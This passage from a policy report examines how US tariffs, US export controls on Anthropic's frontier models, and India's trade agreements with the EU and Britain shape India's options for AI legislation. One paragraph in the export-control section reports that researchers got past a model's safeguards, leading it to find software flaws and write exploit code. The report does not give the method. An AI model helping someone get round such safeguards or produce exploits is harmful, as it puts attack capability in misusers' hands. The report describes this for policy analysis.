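An Indian commerce ministry official told the newspaper that these meetings were not part of the formal BTA talks, whose first phase is mainly about goods, non-tariff barriers, customs and economic security. A first deal could therefore leave AI out. The meetings could still matter, because Washington regards the issues discussed as non-tariff barriers that India should address with or without a trade deal. The trade economist Biswajit Dhar said that informal meetings like these would guide what the formal negotiations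 focus on.

On 25 November USTR proposed the 25% tariff, mostly for reasons related to manufacturing. *U.S. tariff lever to push trade talks* (Dey, 2026) reports that USTR objected to production subsidies, rules that steer 40% of bank lending to favoured sectors, and weak enforcement of labour law. One of its examples was solar panels, where India's manufacturing capacity is almost three times domestic demand. *US proposes 25% tariffs on India* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that USTR also cited "sustained market access barriers". Neither account mentions digital or AI rules among the reasons.

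India rejected the charge of excess capacity and said it wanted to conclude a trade agreement early, according to The New Indian Express' *25% proposed US tariffs* (2026). It has good reason to hurry, because a 25% tariff without a deal, instead of 17% with one, would add about $7 billion a year in duties across all its exports to the United States, before exemptions. India also wants better terms than competitors such as Vietnam and Bangladesh, according to Outlook India's *A Tariff Advantage, Not Yet A Trade Deal* (2026). Vietnam would pay 20% if it finalised its own deal, which is slightly more than India would pay with a deal but less than it would pay without one.

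An American delegation visited New Delhi from 30 November to 2 December, but the two sides did not announce a deal. The commerce ministry called the discussions "positive and forward-looking", according to The New Indian Express' *India, US hold positive discussions on trade pact amid fresh tariff concerns* (2026). India's foreign ministry says the trade agreement is at an advanced stage, Prokerala's *India, US reiterate shared objective of reaching a balanced bilateral trade deal* (2026) reports. USTR will take comments on the proposed tariff until 5 January and hold hearings from 25 January.

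India therefore has a strong reason not to annoy Washington this winter, but there is only weak evidence that MeitY is holding back its consultation paper to protect the deal. The paper missed its deadline more than a week before Business Standard reported the November meetings, and the ministry gives a different reason for the delay. Vaishnaw and Krishnan also repeatedly called for a law between June and October, while the trade talks were under way. They would probably have been more careful if they had thought that proposing one would endanger the deal.

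### What Washington has asked for in public

The joint statement, the fact sheet and USTR's announcement of the July tariffs contain no request about AI legislation. Indian officials know that Washington would prefer light rules, because American officials have argued for them in speeches and Krishnan has called the United States the loudest voice against AI regulation. Washington may have gone further in private and tied a demand about AI rules to tariffs, and the November meetings would have been an opportunity to do so.

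American companies have been more explicit about AI. In comments to USTR, the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, listed measures on emerging technologies "such as artificial intelligence" among the trade barriers it wanted the government to prevent and address. In October, *CCIA Submits List of Digital Trade Barriers for USTR’s Annual Report* (Jones, 2026) announced that another group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had submitted its own list of digital barriers for the report's next edition.

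Public Citizen, an American consumer group, complains that the annual reports "largely regurgitate" lists of public-interest laws that big corporations want removed. If that is right, an Indian AI law that American companies disliked would probably appear in a later report. Being listed carries no direct penalty, and the United States has not imposed a tariff specifically over the Indian rules on payment data and takedowns that earlier reports complained about. But the reports do give American negotiators a ready-made list of demands.

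In July, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) reviewed India's trade policies. They noted its voluntary approach to AI, and many asked about "emerging governance arrangements", according to Kanth (2026), in *Trade*. They also stressed that digital rules should be transparent, predictable and friendly to innovation. The United States and the European Union criticised India's restrictions on digital trade, according to Business Standard's *US, EU strongly criticise India's tariffs, non-tariff trade barriers* (2026). The EU has a binding AI law, so a complaint about digital trade is not necessarily an objection to regulating AI.

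### Three rules India dropped or softened

In 2016 India introduced a digital services tax, the "equalisation levy", of 6% on payments to foreign companies for online advertising. It added a 2% levy on foreign online sales and services in 2020. Google, Facebook and Amazon were among the main targets. The US Trade Representative opened a Section 301 investigation into the 2% levy within months and found in January 2021 that it discriminated against American companies. That June it announced tariffs of 25% on about $119 million of Indian goods a year, but suspended them immediately to allow time for negotiations.

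India abolished the 2% levy only in August 2024, four years after the investigation began. By then, more than 130 countries had agreed to give up such taxes as part of a plan for taxing large multinationals. In November 2021 the United States accepted that India could keep the levy during a transition and dropped the tariffs. The Indian government also had a domestic reason to abolish the levy, since businesses had complained that its scope was unclear and that complying with it was a burden. The tariff threat probably helped bring about the 2021 compromise, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the international plan.

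American pressure better explains the end of the 6% levy. The government proposed abolishing it in late March 2025, soon after the BTA talks began and about a week before Trump was due to announce tariffs on most of the world. The finance minister linked the decision to uncertainty in the world economy. The levy ended on 1 April, but Trump still announced a higher tariff on Indian goods the next day. The Wire reports that USTR's 2025 report had listed the levy as a barrier and that the 2026 edition recorded its withdrawal. India therefore gave up the levy without getting a visible reduction in tariffs. India had already abolished both levies when the White House claimed in February 2026 that the country would remove its digital services taxes.

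**Licences to import laptops.** On 3 August 2023 India announced that companies would need a licence to import laptops, tablets and servers, effective immediately. It wanted to encourage local manufacturing and cited security. A day later it postponed the requirement until November. Katherine Tai, then US Trade Representative, raised the matter with India's commerce minister on 26 August. On 19 October India replaced the licences with an online system that approved imports more or less automatically.

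Emails that Reuters obtained in 2024 are direct evidence of American influence in this case. In them, American officials discussed their lobbying for a reversal, and one diplomat wrote that Indian officials had admitted to mishandling the policy. But the same diplomat described American companies in India pressing Indian officials hard, and Indian shops and buyers feared shortages before the Diwali season. The first postponement also came three weeks before Tai's meeting, so her intervention cannot explain it.

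India quickly withdrew the part of its import controls that would have caused immediate disruption, but it has kept the rest for three years, including the online system, which would let it tighten imports later. Washington has kept complaining. In the February 2026 framework India agreed to eliminate restrictive licensing for American technology goods, but negotiators were still discussing the issue in August, according to Outlook Business.

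In March 2024 a government committee published a draft Digital Competition Bill, which would have put special duties on the largest digital companies whether or not they had broken a competition rule. It would have barred them, for example, from favouring their own products over rivals' products on their platforms. Fines could have reached 10% of worldwide turnover. In May the US–India Business Council, which represents companies including Google, Amazon and Apple, asked the government to shelve the bill. By August 2025 the corporate affairs ministry had withdrawn the draft for further study.

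This is the weakest of the three cases. The clearest request came from companies, not the American government. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose taxes or regulations burden American technology companies, and he made a similar threat that August, but he did not mention India's bill either time. Indian companies were also divided over the bill. Some start-ups wanted protection from Google's app store, while others feared the bill would apply to them once they grew past its thresholds. The government might well have dropped the bill even without foreign pressure.

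The bill is nonetheless the closest parallel to a law on frontier AI. It would have imposed duties in advance on a few very large companies, most of them American, that could lobby in both Washington and New Delhi. Even fewer Indian companies would support a frontier AI law, because no Indian start-up would gain customers if OpenAI had to test its models more carefully.

### Where India held firm

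Dairy is the best-known issue on which India has refused to make concessions. In June it remained a significant sticking point in the trade talks even though other farm products were close to agreement, according to The Week. The February joint statement lists nuts, fruit, soybean oil and wine among the products on which India will cut duties, but not milk or cheese. Tens of millions of rural households keep cows or buffaloes and sell milk, and many Hindus object to dairy products from cattle whose feed contains animal remains. Any Indian government would be reluctant to anger these voters by opening the dairy market.

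India has also resisted American demands on digital trade at the WTO, where the United States wants to make the 1998 ban on digital customs duties permanent. In March 2026 India's opposition was a key obstacle, according to Lokmat Times' *US backs digital tariff ban as India resists* (2026). Joseph Barloon, the American ambassador to the WTO, said in May that he was "disappointed" that the ministerial conference that followed had failed to deliver key outcomes (Barloon (2026), in *WTO General Council Meeting*). Other countries also objected to American proposals there, so India was not solely responsible for the result.

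India's rules on taking down online content are a better guide to how US pressure might affect its AI rules than the disputes over milk or customs duties. USTR had already complained about India's takedown requests in its 2025 report. On 10 February 2026, three days after the commerce ministry published the framework, which included a promise to address burdensome digital practices, MeitY announced a three-hour deadline for complying with takedown orders. American companies run most of the platforms affected. In March USTR again complained about impractical deadlines, but it announced no tariff over them in May, June or July, and India has kept the three-hour limit.

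This suggests that India can pass strict rules on deepfakes and user harm during trade talks without an immediate penalty. The government wants the power to remove content quickly, many voters want protection from deepfakes, and Washington has complained without specifying a penalty. A law to protect children from harmful chatbots would have similar support.

Testing rules for frontier models are more exposed to trade pressure. They would protect the public from dangers that few voters have experienced, and most of the compliance costs would fall on American companies. If Washington offered a lower tariff in exchange for dropping the rules, Indian exporters of clothes and medicines would have a much more obvious reason to support the deal than anyone in India would have to oppose it. The rules are most vulnerable before Parliament passes them, because the government can drop a clause from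 a draft without openly repealing a law.

### How a digital trade chapter could limit an AI law

India and the United States have not published a draft of their digital trade rules. Most digital trade chapters include commitments on non-discrimination, data flows and source code, and each commitment could affect an AI law differently.

A non-discrimination clause would forbid India from treating American digital products worse than similar Indian ones. India has accepted such a duty in an earlier trade agreement, according to Kugler. An AI law that required tests of foreign models but exempted Indian "sovereign models" would clearly be open to challenge under the clause. The finance ministry's ideas on data might encourage Parliament to pass such a law.

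A law that applied to every model above a certain computing threshold would be easier to defend. American companies could still complain that, in practice, it applied only to them. Whether the complaint succeeded would depend on the wording of India's trade commitments. In its recent deals with Malaysia and Cambodia, Washington obtained promises not to impose value-added taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact", according to Global Trade Alert. If India accepted the words "or in fact" for digital rules in general, it would need to show that it had chosen the threshold because larger models are more dangerous, rather than because American companies build them.

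A clause on data flows would limit India's power to keep data in the country. It could block a requirement to store copies of training data or users' conversations in India. It would not block a duty to test a model, report an incident or label a video, because none of these depends on where a company keeps its data. A regulator that wants quick access to a developer's safety records could require the developer to hand them over within a fixed time, wherever they are stored, without breaching the clause.

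A source-code clause would bar India from demanding a program's code as a condition of selling the program there. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada extends this protection to algorithms expressed in the code, but lets regulators demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection. Under similar wording, India could probably examine a developer's code after a serious incident but could not make every developer file its code before release. It is less clear whether the clause would protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, because they are not code in the ordinary sense. The clause would hinder Rahul Gandhi's demand for source-code transparency more than it would hinder a testing law, because testers do not need the code.

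The effect of all three clauses depends on how binding they are and what exceptions they allow. The digital chapter in India's 2022 agreement with the United Arab Emirates has twenty provisions, but Kugler notes that its obligations are soft, so they hardly limit what Parliament can do. In February, the United States asked for rules that are "robust" and "ambitious", which suggests that it wants stronger obligations. Many trade agreements let governments restrict data flows for a legitimate public purpose if the restriction goes no further than necessary, and India could ask for an exception that expressly covers AI safety.

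Keeping AI out of the BTA would not fully protect an Indian law, because the United States does not need a treaty to use Section 301. It used Section 301 against India's digital tax when the two countries had no digital trade agreement, and the term "unreasonable" is broad enough to cover many AI rules. A signed deal might even help India if it settled which rules the United States would accept. The February framework gives India little protection, since it provides only that if one country changes the agreed tariffs, the other may modify its commitments. If the United States raised its tariffs, India could withdraw its concessions, but its exporters would still face the higher tariff.

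## How American limits on access to the most advanced models affect India's choice

Besides raising tariffs on Indian goods, Washington can stop Indians from using the most advanced American AI models, as it did for 18 days in June 2026. The United States has now restricted two frontier models itself, which weakens its case against regulating them. Indian officials also saw how much they depend on companies that an Indian law would bind. There is little sign so far that safety rules would get India better access, or that fear of losing access has stopped the government from calling for a law.

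### The June order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos has fewer, so that defenders can use it to find security flaws.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not detail the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An American official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Anthropic could not check its users'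 nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026) describes the order as the first American export control on specific AI models.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, though it says the Commerce Department's testers agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

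On 26 June the US government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI limited the model to vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

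Foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos 5. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported in July that Washington had kept its export restrictions on the model. But the commerce secretary's letter said that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Even without a legal ban, most foreign organisations still had no access, because Anthropic was coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company released updated versions in September on similar terms, with Fable open to the public and Mythos limited to vetted partners. CERT-In had gained access to Mythos by early November, according to Free Press Journal's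 *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.

### What Indian users lost

Ordinary users lost little because Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so hardly any Indian business could have built a product on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A similar order against a model that a bank had relied on for a year would do much more damage. TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) advises companies to treat their choice of model as a supplier risk. India is Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, according to industry estimates cited by Gupta, so many Indian companies face this risk.

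Banks and payment companies had more reason to worry about Mythos. After Anthropic announced a preview version in April, Razorpay, Pine Labs and the owner of Paytm asked to test their own systems with it, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). The Reserve Bank of India consulted the US Federal Reserve and began preparing guidelines for banks that partner with AI companies, according to NDTV's *RBI In Talks With Banks To Assess Risks Posed By Anthropic's Mythos*. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards* (2026) reports that the Reserve Bank sent commercial banks an advisory on cyberattacks accelerated by AI on 27 April. By late May, Infosys was looking for ways to patch its widely used banking software, Finacle, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws*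 (2026).

These companies needed Mythos, or something close to it, before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic said its early partners had used the preview to find more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws. MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026) reports that fewer than ten Indian organisations in cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance received access at the start of June. The order of 12 June then barred them from the newer Mythos 5.

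The government had specifically asked for CERT-In to be given access. While it waited, the agency tested software with weaker models in an isolated environment, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). On 3 November, more than four months after the first American organisations got Mythos 5, ministry sources confirmed that CERT-In had access to Mythos. They said it would start slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

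In May, Indian officials pressed for Anthropic's models to run on servers in India when banks, telecoms companies and critical infrastructure used them, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Local hosting could give India more control over the data, but it would not have prevented the June cut-off. The order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so Anthropic would have had to refuse Indian users even if the models had run on a server in Mumbai.

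### How the United States now reviews models

The June order was part of a wider change in American policy. Ten days earlier, an executive order on advanced AI had set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, among other measures. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls, Anthropic promised to let government testers test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, saw the promise as an attempt to avoid further delays.

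In *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the Center for AI Safety expects the US government to intervene more often as models become more powerful, and suggests that the government could also stop companies from fully automating AI research.

Early access for government testers so far depends on a company's promise, not a legal duty. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the June order did not meet this standard. In a similar case in India in March 2024, MeitY told companies by letter to get permission for certain models, then withdrew the demand. An Act that specified when officials could block a model, on what evidence and with what right of appeal would give developers more certainty than the June order or MeitY's letter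 did.

Congress is considering whether to let the government block dangerous AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), describes three major proposals that would each grant this power and create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan is sponsoring another, the FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

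None of these bills is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and would have to be reintroduced. A bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. India therefore cannot count on an American approval law to check the models that Indians use.

Krishnan still saw the change as significant. "The loudest voice against AI regulation was from the US," he said on 19 July, "but today they're regulating access to certain frontier models." He added that this "shows how the thinking has evolved", IANS reported. The change does make it harder for American officials to argue that testing a model before release is hostile to innovation, since their own government does it. In late June the United States asked other countries to sign a statement in favour of innovation while it was still barring their citizens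 from Fable 5.

But Washington can vet American models and oppose foreign governments doing the same without contradicting itself. It acted partly because it feared that military intelligence services in China and Russia would misuse the models, according to the South China Morning Post, and it was not trying to protect Indian users.

An Indian testing law could also conflict with American export controls. The commerce secretary's letter refers to a "deemed export", which means releasing controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States. Under an order like the one in June, an American developer could not legally give Indian testers access to a model without a licence, even if Indian law required that access. India could avoid the conflict by accepting the results of American government tests, but it would then depend on tests designed mainly for American security,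 and Washington might not share all the results.

### What Pax Silica promised on models and chips

India might have expected better treatment as a member of Pax Silica, which it joined two months after the original signatories, but the June order made no exception for members. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, points out that the group's declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors only once. The declaration aims to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of technology behind the AI economy. Bhandari had warned in March that the details were missing, and said Washington should assure its partners that it would not withdraw technology arbitrarily.

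Krishnan raised the cut-off, which was still in force, at the Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June. He said American officials had assured him that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", according to Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*. Helberg, the American under secretary of state, was less definite in public, calling the discussions very sensitive and promising a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models, according to *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks*. The promise Krishnan described covers only access already granted, so even if Washington keeps it, India could still have to wait for each new model.

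In November India joined another American-led pact on AI supply chains, the San Francisco Declaration. It covers semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026) also lists cooperation on technology security. Neither article mentions a guarantee of access to frontier models.

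India has had fewer problems getting chips. The Commerce Department rescinded the Biden administration's limits on chip exports in May 2025, before they took effect, and Pax Silica had not brought any new licence requirement as of March 2026, according to Bhandari. India is therefore free to buy chips, but it has no guaranteed supply, and a later administration could restore the limits. India has few alternatives, since it relies on processors from Nvidia and Google.

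Congress could also restrict the use of chips that never leave the United States. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of controlled technology through the internet or cloud services. Senate action was still pending in June, according to TechRepublic. If the bill became law, the US government could require Indian companies to get a licence to rent advanced chips in American data centres.

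None of the accounts cited here mentions an AI safety condition in these arrangements. The closest is the aim of building "secure and trusted AI ecosystems" in the February statement India signed with the United States. Helberg's summary of the statement, quoted in Lokmat Times' *Aim to champion pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation*, also calls for rules that let companies "test, deploy, and scale rapidly". IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* described the statement as a pledge to align the two countries' regulatory systems. In February, alignment would have meant light rules, but since June it could also mean reviewing frontier models before release.

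### Whether safety rules would earn India access

CERT-In got Mythos although India had no AI law and MeitY had not yet published its consultation paper. Anthropic required each organisation in Project Glasswing to meet strict security standards, according to MyInd, whose report does not mention the laws of the organisation's home country. Supporters of a law can plausibly argue that Washington would share more with a country that punishes misuse and guards sensitive technology, but access in 2026 did not work that way.

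A close relationship with Washington did not guarantee access either. The order of 12 June also covered Canadians, even though Canada's government had received access to Mythos earlier that month, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026).

Safety rules could matter more if Washington set clear criteria for sharing models. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should ask for "allied-tier treatment", or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. TechRepublic reports that the Indian think tank ORF has proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor" that would give India access under agreed security conditions.

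Given Washington's fears, its conditions for access would probably include vetted users, secure facilities, records of how people use the model and penalties for passing it on. India's Parliament could put these in a short law on the security of advanced models. Stricter rules on deepfakes or children's chatbots would do little to reassure the Commerce Department.

Competition with China may give Washington a stronger reason to grant India access to advanced models than Indian safety rules would. *Distillation Under TRUST* (Thakker 2026) proposes a corridor for the United States and India to cooperate on distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Thakker's reason is that capable Chinese open-weight models are winning users across the developing world. Washington could accept that reasoning whether or not India passed an AI law.

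### Whether dependence makes India more cautious

India has reason to avoid rules that American companies dislike while it is seeking access to their models. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the company AI&Beyond, told Gupta that case-by-case decisions could turn access into a "bilateral bargaining tool". For example, American officials could privately offer early access to a new model if India dropped a testing requirement from a draft law, and the public might never find out.

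The government's public statements do not show this caution. Krishnan called for separate legislation in July while he was asking for access to Mythos. Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper in October, before the ministry confirmed that CERT-In had access.

Events in November fit a little better with the theory that India was being cautious to please Washington or Anthropic. The ministry sources who confirmed CERT-In's access also warned that "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone", and four days later the consultation paper missed its deadline. But the sources' stated reason was that risks differ between sectors, and they supported a draft framework from the telecoms regulator that would make operators report serious AI incidents. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* had favoured sector regulators a year earlier, before Mythos existed, so the timing is only weak evidence for the theory.

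The companies might accept some binding rules. Anthropic wants rules on frontier models "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all developers, so it would find it hard to object to a reasonable testing requirement. It might resist requirements to host models locally or store copies of training data in India, which could be costly. Other American developers may be less willing to accept tests.

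Anthropic also needs Indian customers and partners, and has agreed to provide its Claude models to 50,000 employees of Tata Consultancy Services. This gives India some bargaining power with Anthropic, but less with the US government, which cut off one of Anthropic's largest markets despite the cost to an American business.

### Whether exclusion pushes money into Indian models

After the cut-off, India put more emphasis on its own models. Government sources told ANI on 30 June that it was supporting them to achieve "strategic autonomy", and Gupta reported that MeitY was speeding up work on Indian frontier models. Neither report mentions new money. The IndiaAI Mission's budget dates from 2024, and the finance ministry had argued months earlier that competing at the frontier would cost too much.

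Krishnan encouraged government departments to set aside at least 15% of their IT budgets for cybersecurity. This could make India safer sooner than building its own frontier model would, because departments can start fixing their systems now.

More computing power may not be enough to produce an Indian frontier model. Bhandari called computing power the main bottleneck, but in October Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* found that India's existing capacity was severely underused despite subsidised prices. Both could be right, because a frontier model needs a great many advanced chips working together, while Indian start-ups and researchers may not have enough smaller projects to make full use of the existing chips.

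India could also look for other foreign partners. Two days after the June order, *National Security vs AI Access* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron had said India and France were exploring closer cooperation on AI.

Gupta found that some Indian companies were increasingly considering Chinese open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen, instead of American ones. These can be much cheaper to run on Indian servers, and Washington cannot switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded. Bindra warned that the United States might see widespread use of Chinese models as a political signal. Companies that switch may not return quickly even if access to American models improves, because they would have to repeat performance tests, retraining and certification.

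If India shifted to Chinese models, it would be more important for a safety law there to cover the companies that host or use a model, because India has little power over a foreign developer that releases one for free. If the government also funded an Indian frontier model, officials would be more tempted to exempt it from testing, even though the United States might then call the law discriminatory.

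## What trade agreements and other countries' AI laws do to India's options

India's trade agreements with Britain and the European Union (EU) limit when its government can demand a program's source code, but the government can still require the tests, documents and incident reports that a safety law would mostly rely on. The EU's AI Act already covers Indian companies that sell to Europeans. South Korea has passed a binding AI law while remaining a close American ally.

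### What the agreement with the EU bars

India and the EU published the text of their free trade agreement in February 2026, though the wording could still change before the signing. Modi is due to sign it in Brussels on 16 December, and the EU's ambassador, Jean-Eric Paquet, expects it to enter into force in the first half of 2027, according to Milwaukee Sun's *India-EU FTA*. The European Parliament has to approve it first. EconoTimes' *India-EU Pact Awaits Approvals as Officials Offer Different 2027 Timetables* (2026) reports that India's trade minister has cited March or April 2027, while the chair of the Parliament's foreign affairs committee expects the middle of the year.

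The source-code clause, Article 9.9 of the Indian Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *Chapter 9 Digital Trade* (2026), bars India from making a European company hand over source code, or give access to it, as a condition for importing, exporting, distributing, selling or using its software in India. The ban also covers products that contain the software, such as hospital scanners. It applies to European governments too, so it protects Indian technology firms from forced disclosure in Europe, as the New Delhi think tank CSEP points out.

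There are two main exceptions. The first lets regulators, courts, police and official testing bodies demand code for an investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case. They must be checking compliance with a law that has a legitimate public purpose, and they must protect the code from leaks. A footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as one such purpose. The second lets authorities demand limited access to code to remedy a violation of competition law or to open up a digital market that new companies struggle to enter.

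Some smaller provisions also let India demand access to the code of software that runs critical infrastructure, to the extent it needs this to keep the infrastructure working. India can also order a company to change its code to comply with Indian law. The chapter does not cover government procurement, so this clause would not stop Vaishnaw from requiring source code from companies that want to join his planned list of approved AI suppliers.

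The ban covers only software that European people or companies own. That includes models from the French developer Mistral, but not those from OpenAI or Google, unless a European subsidiary owns the software. Since most of the frontier models Indians use are American, Article 9.9 would have little direct effect on an Indian law regulating such models. It matters more as a precedent, because American negotiators can now ask for at least the same protection. When Rahul Gandhi complained in February that India would lose access to source code under the American deal, India had already accepted limits on that access in its agreement with Britain.

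The chapter does not commit India or the EU to letting data flow freely, but they must reassess within five years of the start date whether to add anything, including a clause on data flows. Until then, the chapter does not stop the finance ministry from pursuing its idea that companies should keep copies of training data in India, though the agreement's chapter on services might.

### What the British agreement adds

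India's agreement with Britain has been in force since 15 July 2026, according to the British government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 12* (2025), a page it updated that day. Article 12.15 similarly bans demands for source code, but its footnotes deal with algorithms more explicitly. *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) explains that one footnote protects an algorithm as it appears in the code but not in other forms, such as documentation. An Indian regulator could therefore ask a British company for a written account of how its lending model weighs income against debts.

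Another footnote, which recognises "algorithmic accountability", allows authorities to make a company preserve its source code and produce it for investigations, inspections, enforcement and court proceedings. The British government's summary for businesses omits this exception and states that software owners "cannot be made to transfer or disclose source code".

Kushe prefers the British version because the EU agreement lacks its two footnotes, and their absence might let European companies claim protection for an algorithm's logic in any form. Such a claim looks weak, since Article 9.9 protects only source code and doesn't mention algorithms. But the chapter doesn't define source code, so a company could still argue that the term covers a model's weights.

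### Whether India loses the power to audit before launch

Kushe's main criticism is that both exceptions in the EU agreement are "reactive by design" and let regulators see the code only once a case is under way. This would be a serious problem if Kushe were right, because a biased lending system can turn down thousands of people before anyone complains.

The treaty text does not really support this reading. The first exception covers demands for code "as a condition for" import, sale or use, wording that only makes sense if regulators can make some of those demands before a product goes on sale. It also covers conformity assessment bodies, the official bodies that check products against legal requirements, often before launch. An "inspection" or "examination" doesn't require a suspected violation.

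India probably could not require every European supplier to file its source code, because an exception that broad would cancel the ban on such requirements. A rule that let a regulator examine the code when tests had left a serious question unanswered would be much safer legally.

The EU limits its own authorities in much the same way. Kushe contrasts India's position with Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, which gives European authorities access to the source code of high-risk systems. But they can demand it only if they need it to check compliance and if tests and documents have not been enough. If India copied those conditions into its law, the EU would find it hard to object.

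Auditors mostly need things other than source code, such as test results, technical documents, records of past decisions, and a chance to test the running system. Article 9.9 does not restrict demands for any of these. Kushe calls code the starting point of an audit because it reveals the rules and weightings the developer chose. Code does reveal them when the system is a scoring formula written by hand, but much less so when the system learned its weightings from past loans.

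As Kushe says, the EU agreement does not oblige companies to keep logs or old versions of their systems. India's Parliament or a regulator can impose that duty through ordinary law, without a treaty.

The larger obstacle is that India has few rules for an auditor to enforce. The exception lets authorities demand code to secure compliance with "laws or regulations", and the *India AI Governance Guidelines* are neither because they are voluntary. An auditor could enforce the data protection Act or an industry rule, but India has no rule requiring AI agents to be tested. A binding AI law would therefore let India demand more under the treaty.

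### A credit-scoring system from Lisbon

Suppose a company in Lisbon sells a credit-scoring system to a bank in Lucknow. The Reserve Bank of India supervises the Lucknow bank, so it can put most of the duties on that bank and let it get what it needs from the supplier by contract. The table shows what Indian authorities could demand under each agreement if Indian law gave them the power. The EU column applies if the agreement enters into force with its current wording.

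| Demand | Supplier from the EU | Supplier from Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, documents and a trial run before launch | Allowed | Allowed, and a footnote leaves documentation unprotected |
| Source code before launch | Probably allowed for a particular examination, but not as a routine filing | Probably allowed for a particular inspection, but not as a routine filing |
| Records of decisions after a complaint | Allowed | Allowed |
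| Source code after a complaint | Allowed for an investigation, with safeguards against leaks | Allowed for an investigation |
| Preservation of old versions | Not mentioned, but ordinary law could require it | Expressly allowed for source code |

Before launch, the Reserve Bank could tell the bank to run the system on 100,000 old applications and compare approval rates for applicants from different castes who have similar incomes and debts. The bank may not have recorded caste, in which case it would need volunteers or made-up applicants. If the approval rates differed a lot, the Reserve Bank could ask which inputs caused the gap.

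If the supplier's documents state that the system ignores postcodes but the tests suggest otherwise, the Reserve Bank would have a specific reason to look at the code, and the first exception should apply. The bank might also rely on the agreement's "prudential carve-out", a provision that usually lets financial regulators protect depositors and the stability of banks. The carve-out would better justify checking whether the system approves too many bad loans than checking whether it discriminates.

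The Reserve Bank should not simply order banks to obtain the source code in every contract. The ban does not apply to code that a supplier hands over voluntarily, but the EU could fairly argue that a supplier had not agreed voluntarily if Indian banks could not otherwise buy from it.

Suppose that a year after a bank launches an AI lending system, a shopkeeper complains that the bank refused her a loan because of her caste. India's agreements with Britain and the EU both let the Reserve Bank investigate and demand the system's code. But the supplier may have updated the system several times since the refusal, so the current version might approve her. The British agreement expressly allows India to make a supplier preserve its code. The EU agreement has no provision on preservation, but a rule requiring suppliers to keep their old code should be lawful, because keeping it involves neither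 transferring it nor giving anyone access to it.

In both agreements, then, India keeps the powers that would help the shopkeeper most, though the Reserve Bank has yet to use them.

### How the EU AI Act reaches Indian companies

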